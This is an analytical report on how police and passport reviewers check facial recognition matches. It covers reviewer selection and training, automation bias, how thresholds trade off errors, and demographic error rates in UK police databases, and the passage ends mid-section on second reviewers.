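The new test is harder because the two photographs in a pair can differ in head angle, expression or distance from the camera. To make the different-person pairs, the researchers used an algorithm to find the four most similar faces for each person in their database, then asked people to rate the likeness. In a trial with 320 online participants, average accuracy was 75.9%. An agency can split the standard 80-pair form into two equally hard halves and use one before training and the other after. A separate 40-pair form distinguishes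 among people who score highly.

GFMT2 measures how well people match unfamiliar faces in fairly good photographs. It doesn't test memory, the ability to reject every face on a candidate list, or the ability to resist an algorithm's suggestion. An agency can use it to choose whom to test further, but needs to test them on images like those in its own cases to find out how well they will do the job.

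### Setting a cut-off score

A cut-off usually starts from the spread of scores in the general population. A candidate's standard score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which they beat the average:

z = (candidate's score − average score) / standard deviation

Dunn and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which about 4% or 5% of people exceed if scores follow a normal curve. The original 40-pair Glasgow test has an average of 81.3% and a standard deviation of 9.7 points, which puts the cut-off at 97.8%. Only a perfect score would pass, so one careless answer could exclude an excellent candidate.

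A harder test reduces that problem, but luck still affects every score. UNSW Sydney and University of York's *Glasgow Face Matching Test 2 (GFMT2)*, an announcement of the new test, gives a correlation of 0.774 between scores on the 80-pair form taken a week apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to the others. To predict a candidate's second score, multiply the first z by the correlation:

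expected z on retest = 0.774 × first z

A candidate who scores 2.0 can therefore expect to score about 1.55 the next time, which is below a cut-off of 1.7. If scores follow a normal curve, this candidate has only about a 40% chance of passing again. Some people who pass a test are excellent and others are merely good but had a lucky day, and an employer can't use a single score to tell them apart.

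Dunn and colleagues saw this happen when they selected super-recognisers from the New South Wales Police Force. About 1,600 staff completed three online tests. Fifty-four people met a weak rule, which required an average z-score above 1.7 across the three tests, and 15 met a strict rule, which required a z-score above 1.7 on every test. The researchers then gave further tests to 38 people who met the weak rule, including 11 who also met the strict one.

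In the later tests, ten of the 38 reached 1.7 on both memory and matching, 14 on matching only, two on memory only and twelve on neither. The 38 still outscored student controls by an average of about 20 percentage points, and the strict group did so by about 25. On a candidate-list test, the strict group averaged 73% and the full group 65%, so even carefully selected people made many errors.

About one person in 107 met the strict rule, so a small force that applied it would have almost nobody left. Such a force might do better with a lower cut-off that excludes its weakest reviewers, followed by a retest with different faces for those who pass. It could choose the cut-off by testing its current staff on old cases with known answers and finding the score above which people correct more of the algorithm's errors than they introduce themselves. When hiring reviewers, a force should give matching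 tests more weight than memory tests, because reviewers can see both faces at once.

Dunn and colleagues also found that super-recognisers were better than students at remembering faces, but no better at remembering which scene each face had appeared in. Both groups got the scene wrong almost 40% of the time. This matters when an officer claims to know a face from an earlier incident.

### What training courses achieve

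Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses for police, passport, border and intelligence staff. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare individual features. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult, and only two gave error rates.

The researchers tested four of the courses by comparing trainees' accuracy before and after training with that of a control group that took an unrelated or ineffective course.

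| Course | People trained | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half-day classroom course | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three-day course in feature comparison | 32 staff of a UK police service | Small gains, inconsistent across tests |

The half-day result is the most relevant to ordinary reviewers, because the trainees had been comparing faces at work for an average of seven years. Depending on the test, the results were between 5 and 14 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it improved accuracy. Yet 93% of the trainees believed that they had improved, so an agency that judges a course by its feedback forms could keep paying for one that doesn't work.

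The three-day course introduced the method that facial examiners use, but trainees did not perform like examiners afterwards. Examiners' skill might come from their long mentoring and practice, or people with a talent for the work might be more likely to become examiners. Nobody at the 2020 workshop knew of a study that had followed examiners through their training to find out.

Teaching people to classify faces by shape, such as round or square, does not help. Telling people after each decision whether they were right has produced modest gains in experiments. But all 11 courses included some feedback like this, so a few practice exercises are evidently not enough. Trainees can also be taught to focus on the features that best distinguish people. A 15-slide course described in *Face matching and metacognition* teaches them to compare features one at a time and to concentrate on the ears and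 facial marks.

In their 2021 evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues judged that training brings small gains compared with selection. Training is still useful, for example to teach staff about image quality, record-keeping and the limits of the software. If an agency claims that a course makes staff more accurate, it should test them before and after the course with two equally difficult sets of faces.

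### Faces from other ethnic groups

People are less accurate with faces from other ethnic groups, a widely replicated finding according to the UNSW workshop. Noyes and Moreton cite research that found this in matching as well as memory, so having both photographs in view doesn't remove the problem. Super-recognisers show it too, according to work by Bate and colleagues (2019) cited by the workshop. The leading explanation is that people become better at telling apart the kinds of faces they see most while growing up. Similarly, younger people are less accurate with older faces, and older people with younger ones.

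A high score on a test of white European faces may overstate how well a reviewer will do with the people a police force searches for. White and colleagues say that the faces in a test should reflect those in the job. The test also needs enough faces from each group to give a meaningful result. If only eight of 40 pairs show South Asian faces, one answer changes a candidate's score for that group by 12.5 percentage points.

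The effect is also a reason to recruit reviewers from different backgrounds. If everyone on a team grew up seeing mostly the same kinds of faces, the likeness that misleads one reviewer may also mislead the second. A mixed team can reduce this risk if its members judge each pair separately before comparing answers. Towler and colleagues found that averaging the independent ratings of two or three experts brought accuracy close to that of the forensic laboratories, though they did not test whether mixed backgrounds improved it further.

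Testing reviewers is a better way to assign cases than matching their ethnicity to the suspect's. People are better on average at comparing faces of their own ethnicity, but individuals differ so much that the best reviewer for a particular group of faces may not belong to that group.

### Getting matches to the skilled reviewers

Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded the force's super-recogniser unit, argues that police now rely too much on software. According to figures he obtained through a freedom of information request, reported in the New Statesman, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects between April 2024 and March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of the identifications, and Neville says that people made the other 80%.

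Neville still trains super-recognisers, and his figures don't show that they outperform software. The 80% covers everyone who identified a suspect, which may include local officers who had an easier task because they already knew the person. The figures also leave out how many images the force ran through the software, how hard those images were to match and how many identifications were wrong. A fair comparison would give super-recognisers and the software the same images, then check their answers against independent evidence.

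Neville also criticises how forces use the skilled people they have. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury after its software matched him to footage of a burglary in a city he says he has never visited. According to Neville, the force had about 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them before the arrest. If Neville is right, the force had the skilled staff but no rule requiring officers to consult them.

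Noyes and Moreton recommend that less skilled users be able to pass difficult cases to better-qualified experts. Towler and colleagues suggest a fixed sequence for database searches, in which super-recognisers screen the candidates and an examiner or laboratory then makes an independent comparison. This sequence would suit an investigator with last week's CCTV footage, but an officer who receives a live alert has only moments before the person walks away.

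## Setting the threshold and what the reviewer sees

A manager or supplier usually decides once, before any review begins, how alike two faces must be for the system to report them and what the reviewer's screen will show. These choices then apply to every case. They determine how many false positives reach the reviewer and how hard those are to spot. They also affect how strongly the algorithm's answer sways the reviewer.

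### How a label shifts judgement

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people can ignore an algorithm's answer. Participants compared pairs of faces while an on-screen label showed a fictitious algorithm's answer. According to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Participants did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, although the researchers had told them to disregard it.

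Fysh and Bindemann thought the label might draw attention away from the faces. If so, viewers' sensitivity, d′, would fall. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested for this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* and found no such fall. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to compare 12 difficult pairs on paper, with no time limit, and excluded 33 who failed a check using celebrity faces. One group saw no labels. The other two saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair. The researchers told one of these groups that the labels came from a computer, and the other that they came from a person. Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

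Volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the different-person pairs as matches when there was no label, 25% when the label was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people". They correctly accepted 72% of the true matches with the label "same person" and 66% with "different people". The labels did not clearly change how well volunteers could tell the pairs apart (d′), but volunteers needed less resemblance to call two faces a match when the label was "same person" (c = 0.05) than when it was "different people" (c = 0.27).

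A police reviewer nearly always works under the equivalent of the "same person" label, because the system shows only faces it has scored as similar. The rise from 19% to 25% is therefore the relevant change for that reviewer, but it is less certain than the difference between the two labels because the margins of error overlap slightly.

The labels had almost the same effect whether volunteers believed they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted identifications by other people (18%) than by computers (8%). A second reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the software's verdict.

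### Hidden faces and stated accuracy

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a digital mask over the lower part of one face in each pair. Their first experiment had 150 participants. In the second, 497 participants saw masked pairs and were told that the algorithm was right 65% or 95% of the time, though its labels were again right half the time.

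The table gives the share of different-person pairs that people wrongly accepted under each label. The last column is the difference in c between the two labels, so a larger number means the label had more influence.

| Test | Accepted, label "different people" | Accepted, label "same person" | Shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | 17% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
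| Masks, accuracy not stated | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Masks, "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

Masks roughly doubled the label's influence. They also made people less accurate, but no less confident. In the first experiment, the average strength of ratings was 1.88 out of 3 with or without masks. A supervisor can't count on reviewers to notice when they have started to rely on the software. A hood or a blurred CCTV frame might have the same effect, though the experiment tested only masks.

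Stating the algorithm's accuracy seemed to reduce its influence, but only the 65% figure produced a significantly smaller shift than the condition with masks and no stated accuracy. It did not make people more accurate. A police force with a good algorithm couldn't honestly tell its reviewers that the software is wrong a third of the time on pairs of faces. But it could tell them how often the top face on a candidate list is the wrong person. This may happen far more often than expected from the algorithm's test results, because many of the people the police search for are not in the database.

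### Two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues tested whether people rely on an algorithm more when they have less time. They showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces, a third of the pairs for two seconds each, a third for five and a third for ten. After the faces disappeared, participants gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's answer and then gave a final one. The algorithm was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, and participants knew how accurate it was.

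Judging from the paper's averages, people's own answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. After they saw the algorithm's answer, their accuracy rose to 77.6% and 79.8%. The algorithm therefore made up for much of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but at every speed they still did worse than the algorithm alone, which was right 92.3% of the time. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier test, showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

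Participants switched from a wrong answer to the algorithm's right one 1,513 times and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times, so following the algorithm was a good policy overall. But for a reviewer whose job is to catch the algorithm's mistakes, the pairs it got wrong matter most, and people became less accurate on those pairs after seeing its answer. Their accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level when they had two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The differences between time limits were not significant, but the algorithm made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference.

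People who had said they were guessing switched to the algorithm's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had said "definitely".

### Hiding, delaying and shuffling the answer

Agencies could try to protect a reviewer's judgement by hiding the score, asking for a judgement first, shuffling the candidate list or allowing more time. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

Hiding the similarity score while still showing the algorithm's answer probably achieves little, since Carragher and Hancock found that adding the score to the answer made no significant difference. There is more support for hiding the answer too. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, the unlabelled group, who saw no answer, wrongly accepted fewer different-person pairs than people who saw "same person". However, reviewers who can't see the answer also lose the help of an algorithm that is usually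 right. Hiding it therefore makes most sense where the reviewer's job is to veto false positives, or where a formula will later combine the reviewer's judgement with the algorithm's. The system can still store the score and reveal it once the reviewer has recorded a decision.

The benefit of asking reviewers to judge first is harder to assess. Everyone in Hua and colleagues' experiment judged before seeing the algorithm's answer, and they still switched to some of its wrong answers. No comparison group saw the answer first, so the experiment can't show whether the order helped. Participants also couldn't look at the faces again before their final answer, though a reviewer at a desk could. If an agency keeps a reviewer's first and final answers, it can also count how often the software's answer led the reviewer to fix a mistake or make one.

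Shuffling a candidate list would stop the reviewer from treating first position as evidence of a match. None of these experiments tested shuffling, because all of them showed one pair at a time. It might also slow the work or lead a tired reviewer to stop before reaching the right face. A force could test for these effects by giving some reviewers old searches in ranked order and others the same searches shuffled, then comparing their speed, false positives and missed matches.

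More time helps, but the gain may be small for untrained people. Giving them ten seconds instead of two raised the accuracy of their own answers by about five percentage points and of their final answers by about two. A longer time limit is most useful to facial examiners and others who know how to compare faces feature by feature.

### What a stricter threshold leaves for the reviewer

The threshold determines which mistakes the reviewer sees. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch false positives at different thresholds. They compared passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people using four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the score thresholds that would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of photographs of different people.

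These four thresholds define three bands. A pair in the lowest band passes the 1-in-1,000 threshold but fails the 1-in-10,000 one, and a pair in the highest band fails only the 1-in-a-million threshold. The researchers picked the three highest-scoring different-person pairs in each band for each algorithm. Each of 801 untrained reviewers then judged nine of these pairs and three same-person pairs, with no time limit and without seeing any answer from the algorithm.

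Reviewers wrongly accepted about 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. The middle band's rate follows from its published values, d′ = 1.70 and c = 0.41:

z(F) = −(c + d′/2) = −(0.41 + 0.85) = −1.26

That corresponds to F of about 10%. In the paper's figures, the share of false positives that reviewers caught fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting. The paper describes this as detection falling by more than half, but in fact the share they missed more than doubled.

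The decline occurs because a strict threshold removes pairs with only a passing resemblance and leaves the closest lookalikes, which people also find hard to tell apart.

### One million comparisons

A live camera that compares 1,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people makes a million comparisons. Suppose that nobody on the watchlist walks past, so that every comparison is between two different people. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would then produce 1,000 false positives. About 900 would fall in the lowest band, 90 in the middle and 9 in the highest, with one scoring above all three. At the rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured, the number that reviewers accept is:

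(900 × 8.5%) + (90 × 10.4%) + (9 × 21%) ≈ 88

The one pair above the highest band adds at most one more. The other thresholds work in the same way.

| Threshold | False positives sent to reviewers | False positives accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 88 | About 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 12 | About 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | 21% to 29% |

At the strictest of these settings, each false positive is more than twice as likely to get past the reviewer, but there are only a hundredth as many, so the total that gets through falls from about 88 to 2 or 3. The finding therefore doesn't support a looser threshold, but an agency that tightens its threshold shouldn't expect its reviewers to keep catching the same share of errors.

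Reviewers also have to recognise the right person, but they accepted only 67% of the true matches. At every threshold in the study, each of the four algorithms missed at most 1% of same-person pairs. With images this good, a stricter threshold would miss very few of the people the police want, while reviewers might miss many more. The 67% figure probably makes reviewers look worse than they are, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring true matches available above the highest band and counted "not sure" as "different". Three-quarters of the pairs also showed different people, which may have made reviewers more likely to answer "different".

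### How far these rates apply to real cases

The figures of 88 and 2 or 3 are illustrations, and real results could be better or worse. The different-person pairs were the hardest in each band, so ordinary false positives should be easier to catch. Trained examiners would probably do better too. But the photographs were all sharp and frontal, which police images often aren't, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes than a pool of about 2,000 people.

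In practice, reviewers usually also know the algorithm's answer. If a "same" label shifted their response criterion (c) by 0.11, as it did in Howard and colleagues' experiment, and left their sensitivity (d′) unchanged, the 21% in the highest band would rise to about 25%.

Edakoth and colleagues also report that reviewers did better with some algorithms than others. In the highest band, the published values of d′ and c imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false positives from two algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. The researchers suggest that buyers consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's errors. That is sensible, but each algorithm's rate in a band comes from just three pairs of faces, which is too few to rank products. With 801 reviewers, the average for those pairs is precise, but it doesn't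 show how people would do on other pairs.

A buyer could improve on this test by having each supplier's software search the same large set of images at the intended threshold, then giving the false positives to its own reviewers. A standard matching test is not a substitute, because a good score may overstate how well someone will catch errors at a strict setting. Reviewers' d′ was 1.24 in the highest band, compared with 1.64 to 1.75 for people taking GFMT2.

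Edakoth and colleagues cite work by Clothier and colleagues (2024) showing that newer algorithms can make human review harder. An older algorithm might fill a list with faces that share a pose or a shadow with the search image, and a reviewer can dismiss those quickly. A better one finds people who closely resemble the person in the image. An agency that upgrades its software should therefore test its reviewers again, because their earlier catch rate was measured on the old algorithm's mistakes.

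### How long the list should be

In a search without a threshold, the length of the candidate list takes over some of the threshold's work. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more chances to pick the wrong one. If a reviewer had a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each face, and judged each one independently, the chance of at least one false positive on a list of n wrong faces would be:

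1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 18% for a list of ten, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. Real reviewers compare the faces on a list with one another and usually choose one at most, so these figures exaggerate the risk on long lists. They still show why a low error rate on single pairs doesn't guarantee a low error rate on searches.

The best length for a candidate list depends on how far down the right person tends to appear. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm used in the Police National Database, with lists of up to 200 faces. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database, the right person came first 3,510 times and second twice, so reviewers would rarely need more than the first two faces for photographs like these. The algorithm could not process the one remaining image.

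Police images are often worse, so the right face may appear lower on the candidate list. A force could rerun searches from old cases in which it later established the person's identity, and record where the right face ranked for good, middling and poor images. It could then set a list length for each level of image quality.

### Which threshold a published error rate belongs to

The National Physical Laboratory mainly wanted to find out whether the algorithm worked equally well for different groups. It searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody images, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteers' photographs, collected for the Metropolitan Police in 2022, included custody-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. They were mostly of good quality, and none came from CCTV.

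The table's second column gives the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database. The remaining columns give the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one wrong face above the threshold. The groups refer to the person in the search image.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong face, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
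|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The most widely quoted false positive rates, 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, apply to the 0.80 threshold. The claim that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women also applies to that threshold, where the rate for white women was 0.1%. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about five to one (71.6% against 14.9%), but the gap between the two groups grows from about ten percentage points to 57. The ratio alone would make the 0.70 threshold look fairer, although it returned far more wrong faces for both groups.

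At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the miss rate differed by race. The search returned the right person for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at "the operational setting used by police", but does not name the setting. On the test images, that rate is consistent with a threshold of 0.70 or 0.75, or with no threshold. It is borderline for 0.80 and too high for 0.85 or 0.90. The 99% figure and the absence of false positives at 0.90 therefore come from different settings.

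The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, which the Home Office puts at 19 million images. Each extra face is another chance of a false positive. If every comparison carried the same independent risk, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to roughly 20%. This is only a rough guide, since false positives cluster among certain faces and the real database has a different mix of people.

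### Who appears in the wrong results

A false positive in a police search mainly poses a risk to the person whose custody photograph the system returns, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search image. The mix of people the police search for therefore affects who appears on the lists, as does any bias in the algorithm.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong faces ranked first but only about 1% of the arrests. Asian men made up 27% of the wrong faces and 7% of the arrests, and White men made up 29% of the wrong faces and 69% of the arrests. These figures assume a database with equal numbers from each group. The real database probably contains fewer Black women for the algorithm to confuse with one another, so their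 share of the errors may be smaller in practice.

Applying a threshold made wrong results less evenly spread between groups, but it also made them rarer for every group and much rarer overall.

The Home Office answers concerns about bias by saying that a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match. But the laboratory didn't test whether reviewers correct the imbalance. If they rejected 80% of the wrong faces from every group, false positives would fall by 80% for everyone and the ratio between groups would stay the same. To reduce the ratio, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of the wrong faces from the groups for which the algorithm does worst. Since people tend to be less accurate with faces from other ethnic groups, a mostly white team may well reject a smaller share from those groups and increase the ratio.

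### The threshold change of November 2024

According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings on uneven error rates in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

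Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a report by the policing inspectorate HMICFRS, gives slightly different timing. In that account, the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only a year later. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

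According to the council's documents, as reported by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces treated this as a loss of effectiveness, but a potential match is only a face that scores above the threshold, and the figures don't show how many of the lost results were the right person. On the laboratory's good images, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would remove nearly all the false positives and lose about 2% of the true matches. On poor CCTV images, true matches also score low, so the same change could lose many of them.

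To settle the question, the council would have needed to run a sample of searches at both settings and check which of the lost candidates were correct. Forces would have struggled to supply that evidence. The inspectorate found that they often lacked the information to judge how effectively they were using the technology, according to Biometric Update.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The forces' best reply is that a missed lead may leave a violent offender free and that two people check each result before anyone acts, but this reply depends on the checks working. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that investigators didn't always get the training they needed to understand what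 the technology can and cannot do. Biometric Update reports that the inspectorate couldn't establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, so outsiders cannot know which row of the laboratory's table is closest to current practice.

### A newer algorithm still needs a setting

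Some of the trouble comes from old software. The database uses a 2020 version of the Cognitec algorithm, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In its *Summary* (2025) of tests on that algorithm, the Home Office reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation.

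The words "at settings" are important. MCTD, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, similarly noted that variation between groups in the Metropolitan Police's live system was statistically insignificant at thresholds of 0.6 or above. That 0.6 is on a different product's scale from the 0.80 in the Cognitec tests.

At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec algorithm returned a wrong face for 0.6% of Black subjects and 0.0% of white subjects. The laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small to be statistically significant, but a difference of that size could still affect many people in a system that runs around 25,000 searches a month.

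The Home Office says the police can change the new system's national settings later as a matter of operational policy. They could therefore lower its threshold for the same reason as in 2024. Before doing so, they could publish the proposed setting with its false positives and missed matches for each group, and test whether reviewers can catch the extra false positives.

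## Reviewing a police database search and corroborating it before an arrest

In a retrospective search, a trained user passes any likely match to the investigator, who checks it, considers the other evidence and decides whether to make an arrest. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes roughly this sequence for the Police National Database. An error at one step is hard to correct at the next, because each person receives the previous person's conclusion along with the pictures.

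### Deciding whether the image is usable

A search without a threshold returns a full list of candidates no matter how poor the image is, so the user has to decide when an image is too poor to search.

The main things to check are whether the features are visible, whether the face is large and sharp enough to show their shape, and how far the head is turned. It also helps to imagine comparing the image with a clear photograph of a lookalike. If the image doesn't have enough detail to rule out the lookalike, it can't support a match.

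Officers often have a choice of images. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* describes a scheme in Cheshire in which officers and staff view the footage, choose frames that show the face from different angles, crop them and sometimes enhance them. Choosing a better frame adds real information, but enhancement is riskier. Brightening a dark frame brings out detail that the camera recorded, whereas software that sharpens a blurred face may add plausible detail that the camera never captured, and the search is then run on a partly invented face. The user should keep the original, note every change and make the final comparison against it.

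Some police forces have searched with photofits, which are pictures of faces built from witnesses' memories, according to *Facial Recognition*, a guide by the campaign group Liberty. The search finds people who look like the photofit, which may not look much like the offender, and the reviewer has no photograph of the offender to check them against.

An officer who keeps editing an image and searching again until a face appears also makes a false positive more likely. At a threshold of 0.80 in the National Physical Laboratory's test, 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the database returned at least one wrong face. If an officer tried ten edited versions of an image, and each carried that risk independently, the chance of getting a wrong face would be 24%. Edits of one image aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 2.7%. The record should show how many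 searches the officer ran, as well as the one that produced a name.

A reviewer can often tell from the results that the search image is poor. The candidates may share a pose or a shadow with the search image but little else. Two frames of the same person may also produce candidate lists with no names in common, which suggests that at least one frame holds too little information.

### Who is in the database

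A search can only return people whose photographs the police hold, many of whom have never been convicted. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that the custody images include large numbers of people who were never charged. The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, also found that searches included images forces should have deleted, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Someone whose photograph should have been deleted can therefore become a suspect because they look like an offender.

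Biometric Update reports that UK police now make more than 300,000 search requests a year. Forces differ widely in how often they search. Two made over 25,000 requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Less experienced investigators are more likely to request a search, and inspectors found that these investigators often understood its limits less well.

### Reviewing a list of eight

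The best evidence on how well people review candidate lists comes from *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). The Australian Passport Office used face recognition software to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each of a set of real application photographs, the researchers used an older version of the Cognitec software to find the eight most similar faces among more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, while the other half showed only other people. Participants had to say whether the applicant was on the list and, if so, pick the right face. Nobody told them how many lists included the applicant.

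In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The two photographs of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average, and those of each child about six years apart.

The second experiment compared passport staff with other people. Everyone judged 180 lists and had at most 18 seconds for each.

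| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passport staff who reviewed such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Facial examiners at the passport office | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not on the list" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, but would never have caught a fraudster. The staff had worked in the passport office for eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy in either group of officers. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

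The examiners correctly rejected every face about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups when the applicant was absent from the list, and picked the right face about 18 points more often when the applicant was present. They overlooked the applicant about as often as the other groups did, so their advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces, which is the skill a police reviewer most needs. With only seven examiners, the size of the advantage is uncertain, and their lead over the passport staff on lists without the applicant fell just short of statistical significance.

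Participants were right on 52% of the lists for applicants who weren't white and 48% of the lists for white applicants, contrary to the usual finding that people do worse with faces from other ethnic groups. The researchers suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. A reviewer's error rate may therefore depend on how many similar-looking people the database contains, as well as on whose faces the reviewer grew up seeing.

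### What 1,000 searches would produce

The chance that a lead is wrong depends on the reviewer and on how often the person sought is in the database at all. Let a be the share of searches in which that person is absent. Let F be the chance that the reviewer picks someone from a list without the right person. When the right person is on the list, let H be the chance that the reviewer picks them and M the chance that the reviewer picks someone else. The share of leads that name an innocent person is:

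[aF + (1 − a)M] / [aF + (1 − a)(M + H)]

In this example, 600 of 1,000 searches are for people who are not in the database. The passport staff were right on 48% of lists and showed almost no bias towards either answer, so it is reasonable to assume that they were right on about 48% of each kind of list, which makes F 52% and H 48%. Two further assumptions are that the software always lists the right person when that person is in the database, and that half of the reviewers' errors on those lists are wrong picks, which makes M 26%. For the examiners, the reported differences then give an F of 27%, an H of 66% and an M of 6%.

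| Result | Passport staff | Facial examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Person absent, innocent person named | 312 | 162 |
| Person absent, nobody named | 288 | 438 |
| Person present, right person named | 192 | 264 |
| Person present, innocent person named | 104 | 24 |
| Person present, nobody named | 104 | 112 |
| Total leads | 608 | 450 |
| Share of leads naming an innocent person | 68% | 41% |

Reviewers as accurate as the passport staff would therefore name an innocent person in about two-thirds of their leads. This share depends little on how often staff are assumed to have picked a wrong face when the applicant was on the list. That rate must be at least 20%, because the examiners' rate was 20 points lower, and any rate from 20% to 52% puts the share of innocent people between 67% and 73%. The number of people missing from the database matters more. If only 200 of the 1,000 were absent, the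 same staff would name an innocent person in 45% of their leads.

Police reviewers probably don't pick faces as readily as the passport staff did. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or 2%. If Scottish reviewers had picked faces as often as the passport staff, more than half of the searches would have produced a lead. They may have been more cautious, or many searches may have returned nobody worth considering. The 68% therefore shows what can happen but isn't an estimate of British practice. The Scottish figure also doesn't show how many of the 81 leads named the right person.

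### Recording that nobody matched

If 98% of searches give no lead, "no match" is the normal result and does not mean the reviewer has failed. Supervisors who treat these searches as wasted give reviewers a reason to choose the most similar candidate even when none is a good match.

A "no match" result may mean that the person isn't in the database, the image was too poor, the software ranked the right face too low, or the reviewer overlooked it. None of these shows that the person has never been arrested. A useful record therefore specifies whether the image was unsuitable, the reviewer rejected every face on the list, or the reviewer couldn't decide about one possible face.

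The user should also keep the whole list when one face looks right. If the investigator later rules that person out, the other faces show how many similar-looking people the search found, which a defence lawyer may also want to know. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says the inspectorate found that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so someone could become a suspect without any documented reason.

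### When a second reviewer helps

In the Home Office's sequence, the investigating officer reviews the match already knowing that the trained user has accepted it, so this second review isn't independent.

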